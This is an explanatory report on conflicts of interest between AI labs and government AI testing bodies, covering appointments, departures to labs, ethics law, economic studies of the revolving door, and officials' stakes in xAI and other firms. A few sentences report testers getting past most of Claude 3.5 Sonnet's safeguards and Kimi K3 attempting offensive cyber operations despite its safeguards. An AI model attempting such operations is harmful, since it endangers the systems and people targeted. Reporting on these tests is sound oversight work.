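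Nothing suggests that Leung, Irving or Summerfield kept shares in a former employer. But a former lab employee might well still hold some, since vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell. UK AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing a list of the companies each senior tester must avoid, without revealing how much anyone owns.

Selling shares would not end any friendships that Irving and Summerfield have at Google DeepMind. They may also have learned at the labs which dangers to take seriously and which tests to trust. Those judgments are hard to separate from the expertise the government hired them for.

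### Paul Christiano's appointment

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In April 2024 the department announced Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety.

Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people want. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became a separate organisation, METR.

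The month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign if he got the job. Its anonymous sources said the staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider catastrophic risk from AI a priority. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The sources also complained that the department had rushed the appointment without following the usual process.

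Christiano was unusually explicit about his views on AI. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at roughly 10 to 20%. Critics could reasonably ask whether someone who believed this would focus on extreme dangers and give too little attention to everyday ones such as discrimination and fraud. His supporters could answer that the government had set up the institute partly to assess severe risks, and that few people had thought about them for as long as he had.

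The reported objections were therefore mostly about his opinions and associations, and less about the hiring process or his past job at OpenAI. Selling shares would not have satisfied these critics. Having people with different views choose the tests and review the results would have been more useful, because a tester's prior beliefs matter less when a model must meet a standard that others helped to set. NIST was a sensible place for this work, since its main business is measurement.

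VentureBeat's account came from anonymous people inside a large agency, so it doesn't show how many employees agreed with them. No mass resignation seems to have followed. In July 2026 Christiano was still head of AI safety, and Transformer reported that people widely considered CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety research.)

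Christiano also had a more conventional tie to Anthropic, which received less attention. He was a trustee of the trust with power over the company's board until he resigned to take the government job. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, so the tie mainly raised a question of loyalty.

Under US ethics regulations, officials should also generally stay out of matters involving an organisation for a year after working for it or serving as its trustee, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Their agency can permit them to take part anyway. The rule arguably covered Christiano's ties to Anthropic, although he was technically a trustee of a separate trust. The institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 and published a test of one of the company's models that November, both within his first year. There seems to be no public record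 of whether he stayed out of this work or received permission to do it.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as CAISI's new director, but he lost the job within days. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and had previously worked at OpenAI, where he studied how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones.

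The *Washington Post* reported that the administration had asked Burns to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of that report, the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Several later accounts said he had held the post for four days.

A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided "to move in a different direction", Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Her sources said Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department selected someone else. An earlier version of her article had described him as leaving CAISI.

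The two accounts disagree on whether Burns had really started the job, but they can both be right about why he lost it, since the department could have moved in a different direction because the White House told it to. The department gave no reason, so the published explanation for his removal comes from the *Post*'s reporting. Transformer also attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

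That hostility stemmed from a contract dispute. In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute. Mitchell noted that by April, when Burns lost the job, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the dispute.

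The administration could have made a reasonable case against appointing Burns, but none of these accounts shows that it did. He had worked at Anthropic until very recently, so the one-year rule on impartiality would normally have required him to stay out of testing Anthropic's models or get permission to take part. The agency tests the products of only a handful of American companies, so if he had stayed out, a deputy would have had to handle some of the agency's most important work.

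The amount of Anthropic stock that Burns held or gave up does not seem to be public. If he had one of Anthropic's usual four-year stock awards, his roughly 16 months at the company would have covered about a third of it, and he would have forfeited the rest by resigning. Even that third depended on the public share sale in November.

Keeping that third would have created a financial conflict under section 208. If money had been the problem, the government would probably have discussed recusal, a waiver or divestment with Burns before he started. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it removed him because those remedies had failed.

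Officials seem instead to have objected to Burns's association with a company that the administration was fighting. Some may sincerely have doubted his loyalty to the government, but his earlier job at OpenAI does not seem to have caused any trouble, which makes the political quarrel the better explanation. Selling shares could not have resolved that objection, because he could not change where he had worked.

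The episode probably makes it harder to recruit from the labs. A researcher who gives up unvested stock to join the government may now lose the new job in less than a week. Candidates may also wonder whether their former company will still be on good terms with the White House in a year.

### CAISI's leadership after Burns

Chris Fall, who took the job instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, MeriTalk reported. He had no obvious ties to a frontier lab, but he didn't last long either. On 20 July 2026, three months after his appointment, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning.

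A department official told Axios (*Scoop*) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him the "next Director" without mentioning this. The public reports do not establish why he left. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. That wording is fair for Burns but goes beyond the evidence for Fall, whom the same letter elsewhere described as resigning.

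Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. He came from Purdue University, where he had been dean of engineering (NIST, 2026), and had started at NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

By early November it still had not done so. The administration had meanwhile renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

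The formal leadership may therefore matter less than it did. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the agency about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. Cairncross has since lost his post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is acting cyber director until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

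Some critics told AP that the White House might weaken or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. Both are possible, but rules that keep testers independent of the labs do not protect against a White House that wants a particular answer, whether to help a company or punish one.

### Access to models and test results

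Neither institute can force a lab to hand over a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements. People hired from the labs may have helped secure these agreements, because they know whom to call and what to ask for, but the timing gives only limited support for this. In Britain, the labs had already promised early or priority access when the government announced Hogarth's appointment. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not given the British institute pre-release access, even though Leung had joined from OpenAI the previous year.

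Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the American institute reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly had been a White House economic adviser and joined Anthropic only after leaving the institute. Fall, who also had no lab background, was director when CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute evidently did not need a director from a lab to get access.

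The former lab researchers probably mattered more once the institutes had received the models, because experienced testers are better at drawing out what a model can do. It is hard to say how much worse the institutes' work would have been without them, since there is no similar institute without lab hires to compare.

The published results do not seem especially favorable to former employers. In November 2024 the two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The testers used publicly available methods to get past most of the built-in safeguards they tried. Christiano, a trustee of Anthropic's trust until that spring, was then the American institute's head of AI safety.

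UK AISI also found multiple weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the companies listed them in the safety documents they published with the models. Transformer reported that those documents listed no weaknesses found by CAISI. This could mean CAISI was less thorough or more lenient, but it has far less money than UK AISI and less than a third as many staff. It may also have found problems that the companies left out.

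No one seems to have shown that either institute changed or softened a result to benefit a tester's former employer, but outsiders have had few chances to check. They would need to know who worked on each test and whether the testers tried equally hard to break each company's model. The institutes have published some results, but seldom in enough detail to compare the tests this way. Ideally, a second team with no ties to the company would also repeat the work.

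CAISI's work in the United States has become harder to check. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while it implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. In May the Commerce Department had removed details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without giving a reason. NIST still published a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. The two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to Khanna's letter.

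Much of CAISI's public work has concerned Chinese models. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reports compare Chinese systems with American ones, so an unfavourable result for DeepSeek can help OpenAI and Anthropic commercially even if every tester is impartial. The Department of Commerce also expects the agency to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that tends to favour American companies whether or not its officials own shares in the industry or used to work there.

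Some test results reach the public only through the company whose models were tested. Shortly before Fall resigned, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*). That account may be accurate, but CAISI was under orders not to publish, so the public had only the word of the company that benefited from it.

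The finding may not have affected the decision much. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Whether biased or honest, a test could have had little effect on that dispute.

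## Officials who leave government for AI companies

The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, now works for Anthropic, and its former head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The institute had tested both companies' models. People who worked on AI policy in the White House, California and Downing Street have made similar moves. One concern is that former officials may use inside knowledge and contacts to help a new employer. Another is that officials who hope for such a job may go easy on the companies while still in office. The rules on jobs after government deal mainly with the first concern, while most of the research is about the second.

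### Who moved, and what they had worked on

| Person | Public role | Left it | Company role | Started or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Booth-Smith | Chief of staff to the British Prime Minister | May 2024 | External affairs, Anthropic | May 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | British Prime Minister | July 2024 | Senior adviser (part-time), Anthropic | October 2025 |
| George Osborne | British finance minister | 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | January 2026 |
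| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | After February 2025 |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-lead of California's frontier AI working group | June 2025 (final report) | Chief Global Affairs Officer, Anthropic | August 2026 |
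| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) | Between July and September 2026 | Board of OpenAI's foundation | September 2026 |

Kelly had the most direct official dealings with her future employer. TIME reported that she had helped develop President Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. The testing agreement that her institute later signed with Anthropic is hard to see as a favour, since OpenAI reached one at the same time and both companies were volunteering for scrutiny. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her current job as working to ensure that AI benefits everyone.

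OpenAI recruited Christiano on 9 September 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors of its business, so his new role is to oversee the company, and he could restrain it as well as help it. Even so, he was recently responsible for testing several competing labs and now has a duty to an organisation that controls one of them.

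Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, The Next Web (2026) reported. At OpenAI he leads a new team that will work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. He often criticises the industry and the government in public, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company expected to disagree with him at times. Ball preferred lighter regulation before he worked for either the White House or OpenAI. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a strict California AI safety bill.

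Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was an outside adviser to the state, not a regulator. He co-led the working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, the group's 2025 report informed SB 53, a law that protects AI whistleblowers, requires large developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

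According to Anthropic, he became a trustee of its trust, where Christiano had once served, in January 2026 and later stepped down to take the company job. He left a position meant to be financially independent of the company for one that reports to its president. As with government officials, this raises the question of whether the hope of a job influenced his earlier work. There is no sign that he had the job in mind when he worked on the report, more than a year earlier.

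Sunak made AI a priority as Britain's Prime Minister. He led the effort to hold the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and announced the institute that became UK AISI. His only recorded meeting with Anthropic was a round table in May 2023 with the heads of several AI companies, which Booth-Smith attended as a silent observer.

Osborne's case differs because he ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, long before any of these policies. The Information reported that his job at OpenAI is to work with governments around the world on computing capacity, worker training, public services and safety standards. OpenAI presumably values his knowledge of how finance ministries work and his contacts in them.

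### Counting the moves

The largest public count comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that wants a future Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior posts. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 senior Biden officials in the AI industry as of 10 August. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

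These three labs therefore account for fewer than half of the people on the list. The group defines the industry broadly to include chip makers, defence companies, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. It also counts board members. It judged seniority from people's titles and the scope of their work. It found people through targeted searches, so it has probably missed some. The count rose from 98 to over 100 in a week, most likely because the group kept searching.

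The list leaves out everyone who served only under Trump, including Ball. It also includes no comparison with other industries or earlier administrations. Biden's political appointees had to leave in January 2025 regardless of their views on AI, and the labs were among the fastest-growing employers in the country. It is unclear whether a hundred moves is a lot for a government of that size under those conditions. The group acknowledges that cuts to the civil service pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but says they could have found work elsewhere.

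Many of the people it names never regulated AI. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip manufacturing, where one had directed the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio. Others had worked in defence and now deal with national security customers or policy. At Anthropic, a former Homeland Security official runs sales and other work with civilian federal agencies. For these hires, the more obvious risk is that their new employers gain an unfair advantage in winning government contracts.

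### What American law restricts

The main American law on what officials may do after leaving government is 18 U.S.C. 207. It restricts certain contacts that former officials make with the government on someone else's behalf "with the intent to influence" (OpenJurist, *18 USC 207*). It doesn't stop them from joining a lab.

Former officials may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a matter that involves specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not make such contacts about specific-party matters that were pending under their responsibility during their last year in government, even if they did no work on them. Senior officials must also wait a year before making such contacts with their old department or agency on almost any official business, and the most senior,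 such as Cabinet secretaries, must wait two.

Kelly oversaw the testing agreement with Anthropic, so Section 207 presumably bars her permanently from pressing the government about it on the company's behalf. When CAISI renegotiated the agreement after she left, the section would still have allowed her to advise her Anthropic colleagues on what to ask for, as long as she didn't contact the government herself. Other laws protect confidential information. Nothing suggests that she gave such advice, and her job is in a different part of the company.

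The permanent ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, so it does not cover general policy such as a plan for a whole industry. Ball could therefore ask the White House to rewrite the AI Action Plan. If he was senior enough for the one-year limit to apply, it expired about a month after he started at OpenAI. Biden's appointees had to sign a pledge that also restricted some behind-the-scenes help with lobbying for a year, but Trump revoked the order requiring it on his first day back in office. Cuéllar's advice to California was not federal work, so section 207 does not restrict what he does with it.

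The Procurement Integrity Act also bars officials who made certain decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year. FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump’s DHS* described how the deputy chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security joined the contractor CACI less than two months after his office awarded a $983 million contract to a CACI subsidiary. CACI said he had no part in the award and now works in a different line of business. None of the experts FedScoop interviewed called the move illegal.

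The lawyer Dan Meyer said that companies sometimes place a former official in a division far from the relevant contract. He suspects that when a problem comes up, somebody goes "wandering down the hall" to ask the former official for help. Neither the government nor the public could easily find out whether this happened at CACI, and the same is true of advice given inside an AI lab.

### What the British rules restrict

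Britain's Business Appointment Rules go further, because they can limit the work itself. For two years after leaving office, former ministers must seek advice before accepting any outside post, paid or unpaid, according to the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* (2025). Former Cabinet ministers are normally expected to wait at least three months. (Scott Gottlieb, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer 83 days after leaving, which would have been about a week too soon for a British Cabinet minister.)

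The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed both of Anthropic's British recruits. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak, the committee found that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector. The Cabinet Office knew of none specific to Anthropic, and the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It still limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister. He could not lobby the government, initiate contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts.

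Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. Donating the pay weakens the financial motive, though the current guidance treats a job as paid even if the money goes to charity.

Booth-Smith faced a stricter limit on contact. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from any engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, although contact initiated by the government would not break the conditions. He also could not advise on any policy he had been specifically involved in at Downing Street. But his new job included "supporting policy development at Anthropic", and the company said that other staff would handle its lobbying. He could therefore help form Anthropic's position on a future AI law, which a colleague could then take to ministers.

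The two years run from the last day in office, not the first day at the company. Most of Sunak's conditions therefore expired in July 2026, about nine months after he joined, and most of Booth-Smith's expired that May, after a year. Only the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Osborne's two years had ended in 2018. Parliament allows Sunak, a serving MP, and Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, to hold these jobs, but its separate bans on paid lobbying still apply to them.

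The delay probably reduced the value of what they knew. By the time Sunak joined Anthropic, he had been out of office for over a year and a new government had changed some of his AI policies. But a former prime minister's contacts and general understanding of government can last much longer.

The rules also allow contact that the government starts. A former minister may answer a request for information or accept an invitation to a round table, but may not ask for a meeting, offer introductions or promote the company's position outside a formal consultation. A serving minister who wants to hear from a lab can therefore get around much of the restriction by inviting the former minister who works there.

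ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025, days after it dealt with Sunak's case. Sir Laurie Magnus, the Prime Minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, took over responsibility for former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over responsibility for the most senior civil servants and special advisers, the minister in charge told Parliament (Thomas-Symonds, 2025). *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reported that Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, had called it "next to useless". Civil Service World reported that ACOBA's last interim chair welcomed the reforms but warned that restructuring alone would not be enough.

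The new arrangement still depends heavily on former ministers' accounts of their work, which their old departments check, and on companies' promises to keep them away from lobbying. The independent adviser can advise against a job and publish breaches. The government has said it expects ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay, which is small compared with a senior salary at a lab.

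In the Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster*, Labour MP Alex Sobel said he was concerned that technology companies "may be using their huge buying power to water down much-needed regulation". That is possible, but the published record does not show that any of these hires changed a rule.

### Two theories of the revolving door

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether the prospect of a company job makes officials more lenient or stricter while still in government. Some proven cases of corruption fit the leniency theory. Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official, received a nine-month prison sentence after approving an inflated contract with Boeing to improve her chances of a job there.

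The rival theory is that companies pay for skill, which gives ambitious officials a reason to be strict. Companies will also pay for officials' knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when the rules are complicated. An official might therefore favour complex rules that create demand for people like themselves, even if simpler ones would serve the public better.

Studies of patents and credit ratings support the leniency theory. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) examines decisions by US patent examiners, who often leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

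Much of the leniency also extended to other firms that the examiners might have joined, and it was strongest when firms were hiring. These patterns are hard to explain if firms were simply hiring examiners who specialise in the kind of work the firms do well. The leniency towards other possible employers matters most for the theory, because it means that the hope of a job alone may be enough to affect decisions. Other researchers later cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that some of the extra patents were of lower quality.

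*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left credit rating agencies for companies they had rated, using another agency's ratings of the same companies for comparison. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but not those of the other firms they covered. The average difference was only a fraction of a notch on the rating scale. Rating agencies are private companies, but the analysts' position is close to that of a public official who judges a firm and then joins it.

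Evidence from securities enforcement mostly contradicts the concern that officials go easy on industries they may later work for. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had tended to enforce more aggressively, though the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

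These results don't really contradict those for patents, because the effect of a future job may depend largely on what the future employer wants. A law firm that files patents benefits when an examiner approves them, but one that defends companies accused of fraud benefits from tough enforcement, because its clients then need better lawyers. It also wants to hire people who know how to win.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of publicly available CVs to study bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more people moved both into and out of regulatory jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency, one would expect more regulators to leave for banks when enforcement was weak. The researchers thought the pattern better fitted banks hiring people for their knowledge of the rules. But they tracked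 flows of workers, not individual decisions, so some regulators could still have favoured a particular bank.

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, in *Leave the Door Open?* (2026), argue against treating all these moves as one phenomenon. They collected data on 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies and found that movement varied with the person's former agency and seniority, the sector, the new job, and the wait before taking it. They want restrictions to vary with these factors too. The data cover who moved but not how they had behaved in office. The data also exclude companies that were private at the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees below the executive level, where many technical experts work.

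### What could apply to AI

The people who test models at UK AISI and CAISI are the officials most like patent examiners and credit analysts. They judge named companies' products, and a tester who wants to keep working on the most advanced models has only a few possible private employers. The patent study suggests that such a tester might be a little lenient towards all of them. But because there are so few, a tester who hoped to join one lab could also be harsher on its rivals.

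But labs also need people who can find flaws in their models. Someone who breaks through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model has shown a skill that OpenAI or Anthropic would pay for, much as a securities lawyer does by winning a case. This incentive to be thorough is strongest for technical findings that a tester gives privately to the company, and weaker for a public conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release, which could cost the company a great deal of money. A tester could therefore examine a model very thoroughly but still be too lenient in the final report.

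Researchers could in principle check whether testers who later joined a lab had been unusually lenient toward it. They would compare the British and American institutes' conclusions about the same model, as Cornaggia and colleagues compared rating agencies. The institutes currently publish too few joint or parallel tests, in too little detail, for this.

The studies are weaker evidence about people who write policy. Patent examiners and securities lawyers apply existing law, so researchers can count approvals and penalties. The US government has few binding rules on frontier models that an official could enforce leniently. An official who wanted to please a lab would be more likely to leave a requirement out of a draft or make it voluntary, and researchers couldn't count the requirements that someone might otherwise have written. They can't use the 13 to 18% from the patent office to estimate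 how much weaker an AI policy would be.

The theories are hard to tell apart in a single case such as SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the law and later hired Cuéllar, who had co-led the study behind it. A critic could say the law must have been mild if a lab supported it. Someone who favours the skills theory could say the law created a need for people who understand it. Or the law may have been sensible, Anthropic may have agreed with it for its own reasons, and Cuéllar may simply have been well qualified for a job in international policy.

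The evidence from bank regulation will become more relevant as more rules like SB 53 take effect, because officials will have more specialised knowledge that companies want to hire. Researchers will also have enforcement decisions to compare, if governments keep the necessary records. Eckstein and colleagues recommend that agencies collect data on where their former employees go. For AI, the Revolving Door Project had to compile its list from professional biographies and government records, and it plans to use freedom of information requests to find the people it missed.

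## Officials who hold stakes in the AI companies they deal with

Some officials have money in AI companies while in office. The best-documented American cases are Emil Michael, who manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. Michael owned part of xAI for more than seven months after taking office, then sold his stake for millions of dollars. Sacks sold most of his AI and crypto assets and received waivers for the rest.

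### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Michael, a former Uber executive, is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He held his xAI shares through an entity called KQ Partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, the source for most of the dates below.

| Date | Michael | The Pentagon and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Discloses an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million | |
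| May 2025 | Takes office | |
| July 2025 | | Picks xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| August 2025 | Takes over the Pentagon's AI work | |
| 18 December 2025 | Receives a certificate of divestiture for the stake | |
| 22 December 2025 | | Announces a further agreement with xAI |
| 9 January 2026 | Sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million | |

The July awards are weak evidence against Michael. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced them, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards of the same size, up to $200 million each. Michael took charge of the AI portfolio only in August, according to his interview with Pirate Wires (2026).

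The December agreement is harder to dismiss. It added xAI's models to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, open to all its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel, according to Collins (2025), in *War Department to Provide xAI for Government Capabilities via GenAI.mil*. Michael had run the AI portfolio for about four months by then. Four days before the agreement, he had received a certificate issued on the basis that he should sell his xAI shares to comply with conflict-of-interest law.

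Whether he broke section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, depends on whether he took part in the agreement "personally and substantially". Even supervising the people who negotiated or approved it would count, so he would have needed someone else to supervise them. There seems to be no public record of who they were.

In his ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), Michael promised to sell his shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla within 90 days of his confirmation, along with stakes in more than a dozen investment funds, one of them run by Sacks's firm. He could keep stock in the AI search company Perplexity and the AI chip maker Cerebras if he stayed out of matters that affected them. The agreement names neither xAI nor KQ Partners, so the 90-day deadline did not apply to his xAI shares, although his general promise to stay out of matters affecting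 his finances did. Ethics officials may have thought in March that xAI was unlikely to come before him, or KQ Partners may have belonged to one of the holding companies that the agreement does name.

Senator Warren, a Democrat, had sought stricter terms before Michael's confirmation, writing to ask him to sell any holdings that the Pentagon's contracts and investment priorities could affect (Warren, 2025). Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer who criticised the Tech Force, said that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. IBTimes UK reported that the Pentagon did not answer specific questions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations".

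Michael also led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (March 2026) reported that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor. He had already sold his xAI shares when the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which weakens the charge of a conflict over xAI. But he told Pirate Wires that he had studied the contracts of Anthropic and other AI companies to catch up after taking over the portfolio, so he probably still owned the shares when he first objected to Anthropic's terms. Trouble for one of the Pentagon's four AI suppliers could also help the other three. Still, Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons is enough to explain the dispute.

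### What the certificate did, and how much he gained

Officials who sell an asset to remove a conflict of interest can postpone the tax on their profit if they have a certificate of divestiture. They must put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, and they owe the tax when they sell those. Suppose an official bought shares for $500,000 and sold them for $10 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on the $9.5 million profit would be about $2.3 million, and the certificate would let the official keep that money invested for years.

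The benefit is meant to spare officials a large, sudden tax bill for complying with ethics rules. It isn't a waiver, so it didn't permit Michael to work on matters involving xAI before the sale, nor is it a finding that he had broken a rule. Officials must obtain the certificate before they sell, which gives them a reason to keep the conflicting shares while they wait. The Office of Government Ethics' *PA-25-06* (2025) advises agencies on requests involving private sales or assets held inside a company. Michael's stake seems to have fitted both descriptions.

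His gain is uncertain because US disclosure forms list values as ranges. His stake was first reported at $500,000 to $1 million and later at $5 million to $25 million, so it grew by between $4 million and $24.5 million while he held it. IBTimes UK's headline used $24 million, which is close to the maximum.

xAI's valuation suggests a lower figure. Investors reportedly valued the company at about $50 billion in late 2024 and $230 billion in January 2026. A $1 million stake would have grown to about $4.6 million over that period, just below the range Michael reported for the sale. The value he disclosed in March 2025 may have been out of date, or the buyer may have paid more than the valuation implied. Either way, a price near $5 million seems more likely than one near $25 million. His taxable profit also depends on what he paid for the stake, which is not public.

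### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was a special government employee, so he could serve no more than 130 days a year. He took no government salary and could keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) announced that she and other Democrats were investigating whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit.

David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings after Trump chose him as AI and crypto czar, and at least $85 million of that was his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). The White House then granted him two waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI.

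The Lever reported that the crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". That wording allowed him to work on rules for the whole industry, but it would not cover contracts with individual companies or investigations of them.

The *New York Times* investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that both waivers said Sacks had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that the rest was "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The phrase comes from section 208. The regulations tell officials deciding whether to grant a waiver to consider, among other things, the value of the holding, its share of the person's wealth and the importance of the person's role in the matter.

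A small share of a very rich person's wealth can still be a lot of money. Two per cent of a $500 million fortune is $10 million. Comparing a holding with its owner's wealth makes some sense, because someone with $500 million may care less about a given sum than someone with $500,000. But Sacks was the president's main adviser on AI, and the importance of that role should have counted against a waiver.

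Outsiders could not check the waivers' figures at the time. Senators who questioned the crypto waiver noted in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

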